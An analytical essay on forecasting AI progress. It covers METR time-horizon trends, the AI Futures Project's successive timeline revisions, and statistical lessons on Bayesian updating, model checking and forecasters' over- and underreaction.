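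There was some evidence for a slowdown at the time. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noted that 80% time horizons had climbed steeply up to o3 and then returned to their earlier slope. Another placed Opus 4.6 on that line. Some METR staff thought that noise had inflated the 50% estimates for recent models. Greenblatt's forecast also held up fairly well at first. Extending GPT-5's horizon on the new task suite by six months at 170 days per doubling gives 7.5 hours. METR measured 12 hours, which is 0.7 doublings higher and not far outside the noise.

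The slowdown had not appeared in benchmark scores by late 2026. METR's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic suggested a speedup instead, and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

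Results on real work are mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Logistic curves through those figures put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16, which agrees with Naam's complaint that real-world progress is slow. These estimates are rough because they come from four numbers, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand to agents.

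One reason for expecting a slowdown may have stopped being true. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses a chart OpenAI published of how well its pretrained models predict text. The models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits Greenblatt's account. They began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 was far ahead. Toby Ord, who studies how computing drives AI progress, suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test data were small. If the chart is right, the boost from RL could have faded when expected while gains from pretraining replaced it.

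The causal story was still useful because, unlike a curve, it gave forecasters conditions to check, such as RL's share of computing and the returns from pretraining. A forecaster watching those could have shortened her doubling time when pretraining improved, before she had enough new readings to fit a line. The mistake was to assume that fast growth would end when one of its causes ran out. If the faster rate held, a one-year forecast using a doubling time of 170 days, instead of the 123 days METR had by February, would be too low by a factor of about 1.8.

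Knowing what caused a break also helps forecasters judge whether the current pace will last. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough could have started Anthropic's acceleration but can't explain why it has gone on so long. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, which should continue and probably grow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it, and he adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Spending can't keep accelerating indefinitely, and Anthropic can't keep catching up once it reaches the frontier, so on his account growth should slow. One year of index scores is consistent with both explanations.

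The opposite error is to extrapolate that one year indefinitely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also said the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Forecasters in late 2026 should still give substantial weight to a return to slower growth, starting from the level AI has now reached. They should raise that weight if growth in spending slows and benchmark progress slows with it, and lower it if benchmark progress keeps accelerating after spending levels off.

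## When the model itself has to change

A forecaster who decides how much old data to use in estimating a growth rate is still using the same model. Changing that rate when new data arrive is *updating*. If she decides that progress also depends on how much AI helps its own developers, and adds that to the equations, she is *respecifying* the model. Once she has stated a prior and a likelihood, Bayes' rule fully determines how to update. It doesn't determine when to respecify the model or what to add, so she has to use her own judgment.

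The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research, publicly changed its forecasts four times between December 2025 and November 2026, sometimes by changing a number and sometimes by changing the model. Daniel Kokotajlo runs the group, and Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead forecast with him. They mainly follow two milestones. A company has an *Automated Coder* when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a *Superhuman AI Researcher* when it would rather lose all its human researchers than do without the AI.

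### The hypothesis nobody listed

Suppose the forecaster who allowed only seven-month and four-month doubling times measures 5 doublings over a year, with a standard error of 0.5. She becomes practically certain of the four-month trend, even though a reading that high had a 1 in 32,000 chance under that trend.

She could protect herself by reserving some probability, say 5%, for "none of these". To update that share, she has to make up a figure for how probable the data are if all her hypotheses are false. If she assumes that growth could then be anything from 0 to 10 doublings a year, all equally likely, the reading of 5 raises the share from 5% to 98%. If the range runs to 100, the share rises to 80%, and if it runs to 1,000, to only 28%. The share rises less because a wider range gives each possible reading a lower probability.

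Even 28% is more than five times where she started, so the reserve works as an alarm. It also stops her from becoming certain of the four-month trend. But its only forecast for next year is the one she made up to fill it. Her even spread over growth rates is one more hypothesis about growth, and it doesn't allow for the possibility that the series has stopped measuring the same thing or that progress now depends on something her model leaves out.

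A forecaster who reserves some probability for errors in her model also has to decide where in the forecast to put it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group's August revision, Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He cut these figures to 60% and 80% because he thought they were too confident, partly because of "unknown unknowns". Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model. He had done the same with an earlier model, choosing a median of 2030 when the model gave December 2028, and was glad he had.

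Both men put the reserve on the late side. That makes sense for a building project, where most surprises are delays. Three months later the surprise came on the early side, where neither had added any reserve.

Once she thinks of a new hypothesis, she needs a prior for it. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), proposed that the old hypotheses should keep their odds relative to one another. After Opus 4.6's 12-hour reading, the forecaster in the earlier example gave 71% to the four-month trend and 29% to the seven-month one. If she then thinks of a three-month trend and gives it 20%, the other two fall to 57% and 23%. The rule doesn't tell her whether 20% is right, and she has to choose that number after seeing the data.

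### Checking a model against its own predictions

Bayes' rule compares the models on the list, so it can't show that all of them are bad. To check for that, Box suggested in 1980 comparing the data with the predictive distribution the model gave beforehand. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi made this kind of check central to their account of Bayesian work in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013). They argue that a statistician usually knows every model on the list is false, and so should treat a model as a conjecture, work out what data it implies, and look for ways the real data differ. A model can fail this test before anyone has a better model.

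The usual method is to fit the model, simulate many data sets from it, and see whether the real data would look odd among them. The analyst chooses which feature to compare, such as the length of a run of readings on the same side of the trend line. If the noise were independent, six readings in a row on the same side of a well-established line would occur once in 32 times, so such a run suggests a change of slope or an error that the readings share. A comparison of averages could miss it.

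A model looks better than it is when a forecaster checks it against the data she used to fit it. The forecaster who expected 2 doublings a year and saw 4 had given a reading that extreme a 0.5% chance. After updating, she expects 3, with a standard deviation of 0.61 for a new reading, and gives a reading as extreme as 4 a 10% chance. The reading looks less strange only because her estimate has moved halfway toward it. The forecast she made before seeing the reading is a fairer test of the model.

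A model that makes many predictions will miss a few by chance, so one miss is a weak reason to rebuild it. A miss is a stronger reason if it is in the quantity the model was built to forecast.

### The AI 2027 model and its critic

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, its first well-known forecast, in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for a runaway acceleration of AI progress moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Other team members had later medians, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

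The AI 2027 scenario came with a model of when AI would match the best human programmers. In 2025, a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of that model. According to the extracts in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, titotal thought people shouldn't act on a model unless it had "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data", and that this one had neither.

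The authors replied that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely and that they used other evidence themselves. They conceded that a graph they had publicised did not show a typical run of the model, and they dropped one of their arguments for expecting growth to be faster than exponential. They also agreed that their forecast for RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, did not fit well with their forecast for time horizons, and that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out. They had kept it from a version of the model they built before METR published its time horizons. They awarded titotal $500 for finding the errors.

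Titotal declined to offer a replacement model, arguing that it would be just as shaky and would only make people overconfident. Titotal instead recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Gelman and Shalizi's account supports rejecting a model without replacing it, since a bad model is bad whether or not a better one exists. But their account is less help to someone who must choose a date, because that person has to turn even "extreme uncertainty" into a wide distribution before comparing plans.

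By November 2026 the group's forecasts had returned to 2027, but this doesn't show that the old model was sound, because a badly built model can give a date that later looks plausible. To defend the old model's structure, the group would need to show that the intermediate steps happened for the reasons the model gave.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding.

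Early evidence seemed to support this change. According to the blog Second Thoughts, the group's own grading of *AI 2027* found that AI's speed-up of software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The group estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but that average relied mostly on benchmark scores and data-centre construction.

In April the group moved its dates earlier again, for reasons given in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo and Lifland switched to METR's new task suite and added three new models, including Opus 4.6. They also shortened their assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median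 for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

These changes affected the model's data and inputs but not its structure. A simple extrapolation shows how much each change matters. It starts from the 27-minute time horizon that METR measured for Opus 4.5 at 80% success and counts 2,000 hours as a year of work. The table gives the number of months until the horizon reaches the requirement.

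| Doubling time | Three years required | One year required |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 75 | 67 |
| 4 months | 55 | 48 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 31 | 29 |

Cutting the requirement from three years to one saves at most nine months, while cutting the doubling time saves about 18 to 21 months. The shape of the curve matters at least as much, since shrinking doubling times bring the date forward by another 20 to 24 months. The requirement hardly matters on that curve because the last few doublings take so little time. The group's full model also simulates AI speeding up its own development, so its dates differ from these. But this simpler version shows why a forecaster should debate the shape of the trend before the requirement.

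### Two more ways to reach the same date

The August revision changed the model's structure. Lifland and colleagues added two other methods because they thought the time-horizon method had two serious weaknesses: nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and people disagree strongly about how fast the curve bends upward.

One of them uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assume that the gain, which is the uplift minus one, grows exponentially. If the uplift is $U_0$ today and an Automated Coder corresponds to $U_A$, the time left is

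$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{U_A-1}{U_0-1}$$

where *d* is the doubling time of the gain. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and so he gets May 2028.

The inputs are uncertain. Anthropic's staff surveys put the uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, which implies that the gain above 1 doubled every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months to correct for Mythos Preview being above trend, then to five months in deference to colleagues who expected slower growth. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Changing one input at a time gives these dates.

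| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Milestone needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The present uplift affects the forecast most, and a company could measure it now. Measuring it better would improve the forecast more than a long argument about the milestone.

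The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so the group guessed a company's revenue when it reached the milestone and worked back to a capability level. They pointed out that revenue also depends on how many chips a company uses to serve customers and on its profit margins.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason to be more confident. It was a weak reason, because he had chosen the inputs for each method himself and all three feed into the same simulation of how AI speeds up its own development. An error in the simulation would shift all three dates together. Kokotajlo's overall median for an Automated Coder was now November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030.

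### Keeping only the runs that match

In November METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to imply that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. That fits METR's numbers, because 80% of a 0.9-fold gain is a gain of about 0.7. Kokotajlo's August version, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The December model had lowered its estimate of this same quantity, the speed-up before full automation.

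Lifland and colleagues at first updated the forecast without rebuilding the model. Each run of the model draws input values from ranges they had chosen and simulates a possible future. They kept the ranges, discarded the runs that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and took the forecast from the rest. Statisticians call this general method of updating *approximate Bayesian computation*, and Donald Rubin described the idea in 1984.

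The filtered runs gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler methods gave later dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Filtered simulation | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Software uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
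| Uplift that company staff report | Mid-2028 |

*Research taste* is skill at choosing good experiments. Lifland and colleagues explain that the filtered runs are faster than the straight line because they usually start with more research taste, about that of a median human researcher in September 2026, and because they let further automation speed things up. When the authors also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because the runs that passed only the November test had typically been growing faster.

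### A toy version of the filter

A simulation with two unknowns shows where that extra speed comes from. Suppose a forecaster is unsure how much AI was speeding up progress in May 2026 and how fast the gain has grown since. Her best guess for May is a speed-up of 1.1 times (a gain of 0.1), with a standard deviation of half a doubling. She expects the gain to double in the six months to November, with a standard deviation of one doubling. She therefore expects a speed-up of 1.2 times in November and gives 1.7 or more a chance of about 5%. Her milestone is a tenfold speed-up.

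She simulates 10,000 runs and keeps those whose speed-ups are within 0.05 of the ones she observed. The table shows roughly what she should expect, with each date calculated from the typical values in those runs.

| Condition | Runs left | Typical speed-up in May | Doublings of the gain in six months | Tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1.10 | 1.0 | August 2029 |
| 1.7 in November | 200 | 1.13 | 2.4 | August 2027 |
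| 1.7 in November and 1.2 in May | 60 | 1.18 | 2.0 | October 2027 |

The first filter more than doubles the growth estimate, although nobody had measured growth. The gain doubles more than twice in six months in 16% of all runs, but in 84% of the 200 that survive. The forecaster's estimate of the level in May could have been wrong instead, but her range for growth had four times the variance of her range for the level, so four fifths of the surprise goes into the growth estimate. If she had kept her old growth rate and restarted from 1.7, the milestone would arrive in September 2028. The other 13 months of the shift come from how wide she happened to make the two ranges, and modellers rarely choose those widths with this use in mind.

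The second filter measures the level in May directly, so the forecast attributes less to growth and the date moves later, as it did for Lifland and colleagues. It also leaves only 60 runs, so the earliest tenth of the forecast rests on six. Another condition that only a tenth of the runs met would leave six in total. A forecaster can simulate millions of runs so that more pass the filters, but those runs will still come from a part of her ranges that she probably never examined.

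A narrow filter also treats the observation as exact, but METR's own range, from 1.3 to three times the old pace, implies an uncertainty of a doubling or more in the gain. If the toy forecaster gives the 1.7 a standard error of one doubling, and weights each run by how well it fits instead of keeping or discarding it, her date moves from August 2027 to about February 2028.

The filtered runs imply that AI's research taste in September was close to a median researcher's, which can be checked. The only direct measurement available, TasteVal's results for Opus 5.5, is consistent with this and supports the filter more than a good fit to 1.7 could.

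Lifland and colleagues all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, though they did not adopt February as their forecast. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi, who thinks these updates came months late, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

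### What the model may have missed

Lifland and colleagues then asked why their model had been wrong. They tried different inputs and structures, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their top candidate explanations is how the model handles coding by AI that is just short of an Automated Coder. If such AI already helps much more than the model assumed, the speed-up should persist and grow.

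Halstead had pointed out a different weakness in August. The model's input data had not changed since the previous December, and they poorly captured a rumoured backlog of pretraining improvements, which could make progress in 2026 unusually fast. If the backlog explains the surprise, part of the speed-up is temporary. A filter in which only automation can speed up progress would attribute the whole speed-up to AI's help.

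One critic of fast-progress forecasts argues that something other than AI has already caused one speed-up, the ECI's in 2024, which came at least 18 months before AI could have helped researchers much. The estimated AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 depends on METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the recent acceleration. If the true share were 40%, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.36, and the toy model's milestone would move from August 2027 to spring 2028.

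Naam wants a larger change. He doesn't blame forecasters for relying on benchmarks when they had nothing else, but he thinks they should now build their models on data about how AI performs inside companies. That data can't yet replace benchmarks, but forecasters could also use it to check the simulated runs, which should reproduce both METR's estimate and OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks.

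### Bio Anchors: a sound equation with a bad input

A forecast can miss by years without its structure being at fault. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report, usually called *Bio Anchors*, on when someone might train an AI able to transform the economy. She estimated how much computation the training would take, using the human brain and evolution as guides, and then asked when a developer could afford it. The affordable amount is a product of three things:

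$$\text{effective computation} = \text{spending} \times \text{computation per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Algorithmic efficiency rises when better methods get the same result from less computation.

Scott Alexander wrote in a later post-mortem, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built a similar model, were close on spending and computation per dollar. They ignored the length of training runs, which seemed a reasonable simplification at the time. Their large error was expecting algorithmic progress of 30% a year when it was 200%.

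Algorithmic efficiency rises 3.7-fold over five years if it grows 30% a year, and 243-fold if it grows 200% a year. Suppose that higher spending and cheaper chips together triple the computation developers can afford each year, and that the target is a million times today's effective computation. Developers would reach it in about ten years with 30% annual algorithmic progress and in a little over six with 200%.

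The repair is easy because the analyst keeps the equation and replaces one number. The equation also omits run length, but she can multiply it in without changing the other factors. The bad number came mainly from one paper, which measured how much less computation later programs needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. A prior based on many tasks, as in a hierarchical model, could have shown how much the rate varies and given a rate of 200% a reasonable chance.

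The Bio Anchors diagnosis is convincing because other researchers measured algorithmic progress without using the forecast that failed. The AI Futures Project does not yet have such a measurement for the causes of its November surprise. Many combinations of inputs can produce a speed-up of 1.7, so you can't tell from a good fit which one is right.

### Using the same data twice

Once a forecaster has seen a surprise, it is hard to keep it out of the prior for her next model. Suppose the forecaster who saw Opus 4.6's 12-hour reading had listed the three-month doubling time from the start, with a prior of 20%, and split the rest equally between four months and seven. The reading would have raised the probability of the three-month trend to 37%. If she instead adds that trend after seeing the reading, gives it a prior of 37% because the reading makes it look about that likely, and then applies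 Bayes' rule to the same reading, she counts the measurement twice and gets 53%.

In practice, the same evidence can affect a forecast twice. In April, because of Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time and lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder. Both changes moved his date earlier, and they count some of the same evidence twice unless he was impressed by something that Opus 4.6's time horizon doesn't measure. In November, METR's report supplied the condition for the filter, and Lifland and colleagues also named it as the biggest influence on their overall judgment. They had other evidence too, but agreement between the filtered model and their own opinion adds little support because both drew on the report.

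It helps to choose the inputs before seeing what date they produce. Lifland and colleagues say they did their best to do this in August, but admit that Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs. This admission is more useful than a promise of objectivity because it lets readers discount his figure.

Dated forecasts matter for a similar reason. The group keeps its August forecasts online, so readers can see that they gave the November surprise a probability under 4%, and don't have to rely on the authors' memory, which could be biased. A forecaster who changes the model should also keep running the old version. In 1984, Dawid proposed that statisticians judge models by how well they predict each observation from the ones before it. By that standard, the new model gets no credit for fitting the surprise that prompted it, and the comparison between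 the two versions starts with the next observation.

Held-out data give a quicker but weaker test. Epoch AI compared candidate curves by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. On three of four measures of capability, two separate straight lines did best, and progress had clearly sped up compared with a single line through all the data since 2023. But an analyst who already knows how the series ended can choose candidate curves with that in mind.

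Only future data is fully held out, and some forecasts are easier to test than others. Half the filtered runs have a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. If none has appeared by then, the evidence would favor a rival model that gave only a 10% chance of one, but by just 1.8 to 1, which is weak evidence. Outsiders may not even know whether one has appeared, since the milestone depends on what a company would be willing to give up. A public measure that can be checked sooner would test the model better. The August version already converts its simulated progress into ECI points, starting from a score of 161 that rises by 15 points a year. The filtered runs therefore imply a path for the ECI in early 2027, and the group could publish it before Epoch AI scores the next models.

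## Whether forecasters update too little, too much or too late

In less than a year, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later once and earlier three times. Those revisions could be a sensible response to events, an overreaction, or a delayed response to evidence that was already public. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because nobody knows what the right forecast was on a given day. But a coherent forecaster's forecasts follow two rules whatever the evidence, and researchers can check whether real forecasts follow them.

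### Two rules for a coherent forecaster

A coherent forecaster can't expect her forecast to rise or fall on average. If she gives an event a 40% chance today and expects to give it 50% next month, she should give it 50% now. She may think a rise is more likely than a fall, but then the possible fall has to be larger. Suppose she is at 70% and thinks there is a 75% chance of news that would lift her to 80%. If that news doesn't come, she has to drop to 40%, because 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70. Her forecasts form a *martingale*, a series whose expected next value equals its current value.

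The other rule says how much she should move. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, compare two quantities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in her probability π. *Uncertainty* is π(1 − π), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a single step from *a* to *b*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

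$$(b-a)^2 - \big[a(1-a) - b(1-b)\big] = (2a-1)(a-b)$$

When her forecast is *a*, the first bracket on the right is a fixed number, and the second averages zero because she can't expect her forecast to move in a particular direction. So on average, her movement must equal her reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of news she receives.

For example, the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

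Now suppose a forecaster says 30%, then 60%, 40% and 80%. Her movement is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.29. Her uncertainty has fallen by only 0.05, from 0.21 to 0.16, so she has learned little for how much she changed her mind.

One such path proves almost nothing, because the news may really have gone back and forth. A coherent forecaster who starts at 30% will have moved 0.21 on average by the time the question resolves, but the total varies a lot. Augenblick and Rabin's bound allows it to exceed about 2.5 in up to 5% of cases, so a single path would need more than eight times the movement in the example to look clearly incoherent.

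With 100 unrelated questions that all start at 30%, the average movement would be close to 0.21, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05. If all 100 followed the path in the example and 80 of them then resolved as yes, the average would be 0.45, more than four standard deviations above 0.21.

Augenblick and Rabin ran this test on nearly 600,000 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Volunteers who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. The correlation was 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average.

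Random error in the reported numbers can look like overreaction. If a forecaster reports a number five points too high by mistake and corrects it in the next forecast, the test counts both changes as movement, though the forecaster learned nothing. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applied the test to AI agents, found that such errors would make the test label even a rational agent over-reactive. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, for forecasts near 50%, errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 points to explain what they found in the volunteers, which seems too large for slips and rounding.

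The test works for forecasts of a date or a time horizon only if the forecaster also says how uncertain she is. Her expected squared movement should then equal the fall in her variance. The forecaster who expected growth of 2 doublings a year and saw a reading of 4 went from a variance of 0.25 to 0.125, so her typical move should have been about 0.35 doublings, but she moved a full doubling. She followed Bayes' rule exactly, so the likely fault is that she was too sure of her prior or her data. Ajeya Cotra was probably too sure of one or the other as well, since her jump from 24 hours to over 100 was about two and a half times the standard deviation that her January percentiles imply.

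### Weak signals and strong ones

The psychologist Ward Edwards concluded in the 1960s that people update in the right direction but not far enough, which he called *conservatism*. In his best-known example, one bag of poker chips is 70% red and another is 30% red. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people say the chance that it is the mostly red bag is 70% to 80%, but the right answer is 97%. Edwards roughly estimated that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as they should after one.

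Conservatism, the tendency to update too little, depends on the strength of the evidence. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) ran three experiments and found that conservatism shrank as each observation became less informative. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) asked whether people would update too much if the evidence was weak enough. Earlier studies of this type had not tested how people respond to just one observation that points to the right answer less than 60% of the time.

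They showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked which deck it came from. When the card's suit was a good guide, people updated too little. When it was right less than 60% of the time, they updated too much, and they treated the weakest cards as if they were twice as informative as they were. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), an earlier version of the paper, fitted a curve to the answers:

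$$\hat S = 0.88\,S^{0.76}$$

Here *S* is the true strength of the evidence, measured as the logarithm of the odds it should produce when starting from even odds, and $\hat S$ is the strength people assign to it. The table applies the curve to six cases.

| Right answer | Typical answer | Weight given to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 53% | 161% |
| 55% | 56% | 129% |
| 64% | 64% | 100% |
| 71% | 69% | 91% |
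| 90% | 83% | 73% |
| 99% | 94% | 61% |

The 71% in the table is also the probability that the forecaster in the opening example gave to the four-month trend after Opus 4.6. People update by roughly the right amount on a reading of about that strength. A typical person would give too much weight to a single product launch, which deserves almost none, and too little to a year of consistent readings, which deserve a great deal.

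The pattern held outside the card game. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each event in a game. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket means little, and underreacted in the fourth. Prices in betting markets and of options on the S&P 500 stock index also moved too much when the outcome was far off. About two weeks before an option expired, the excess movement in its price disappeared or reversed.

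People also seem to react differently depending on the question. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), participants given the same information underreacted when inferring the underlying state and overreacted when forecasting the next outcome. If forecasters of AI do this too, they could be slow to accept that growth has changed and still give the latest model too much weight when predicting the next one.

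In *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, Bastianello and Imas (2025) summarise surveys in which economic forecasters mostly overreact. The forecasters underreact more at short horizons and when a series is persistent, meaning that its changes tend to last. Frontier benchmark scores are very persistent, since the record never falls. By analogy, forecasters would update too little about next year's scores and too much about events ten years away. The analogy is loose, because economic series rarely grow several-fold a year.

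In 2005, Cade Massey and George Wu tested how people respond to breaks, using a process that could switch from one state to another. People overreacted when switches were rare and the signals noisy, and underreacted when switches were common and the signals clear. They focused on the signal and gave too little weight to the kind of process that produced it. AI forecasters don't know how often breaks happen, so they can't easily tell which of these mistakes they risk making.

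### Do small steps help after a break?

The best forecasters in the tournament that supplied Augenblick and Rabin's data usually made frequent, small revisions. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions, half of which were open for less than about 81 days. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, $2(1-f)^2$, where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be right. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

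To avoid circular results, they measured each person's updating habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other half.

| Updating habit | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

The typical person made one forecast and revised it once, by about 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, who worked in teams and were analysed separately, made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time.

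Forecasters who made small updates did better mainly because their first forecasts were already close, so their success doesn't show that people should make smaller updates. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every update 30% smaller, the final forecasts got worse, by up to 4%. Making updates 20–30% larger improved them by 0.3%, and 65% of forecasters would have gained from larger updates.

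That can be true even though Augenblick and Rabin found too much movement in largely the same data. Suppose someone starts at 70% on a question that a well-informed person would put at 20%, and then moves to 40%. Her movement is 0.09 and her uncertainty has risen by 0.03, so the test flags excess movement. But her first forecast was much too high, and she would have done better to move further.

Even a forecaster whose initial probability was right has to make large updates after a trend breaks. In the earlier example of a model that landed 1.5 doublings above the trend, the probability of a break rose from 5% to 47% after one reading and to 98% after a second. If she had moved 11 points each time, as superforecasters typically did, she would have been at 27% after two readings and would have needed nine to reach 98%, which would take more than two years at one reading every three months.

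A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule through a real break will look incoherent on that question. The path from 5% to 98% has a movement of 0.44 but reduces uncertainty by only 0.03. Movement and uncertainty reduction are still equal on average, because a coherent forecaster who starts at 5% sees the break happen only one time in 20. In the other 19 cases, her probability drifts down to zero with hardly any movement. An analyst who studies only the trends that broke will therefore conclude that good forecasters started too low and moved too much, even if neither is true.

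Atanasov and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to settings with frequent large shifts, such as sport or clinical trials. They think a lack of regime changes in politics is unlikely to explain their findings, since their questions covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis, and forecasters who updated in small steps were also more accurate on questions where the status quo changed. But most of those questions closed within a few months, whereas a change in the growth rate of AI affects every later reading, so a forecaster who adjusts slowly keeps making errors.

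### The scored record on benchmarks

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of four AI benchmarks, and a year later he compared them with the results. The forecasters had expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to reach about 13%, but it reached 50%. They had expected 57% on the exam-style test MMLU, and the best model scored more than 65%. Both results were outside their 90% intervals. If the four forecasts were independent and the intervals were right, two or more misses would happen about 5% of the time. Progress was slightly faster than forecast on video recognition, and slower than forecast on classifying images altered to fool the model.

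The same thing has happened since. In an October 2026 review, Todd scored forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions. By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

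Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored himself too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Measure | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours, most panellists' forecast for the end of 2026, in April |

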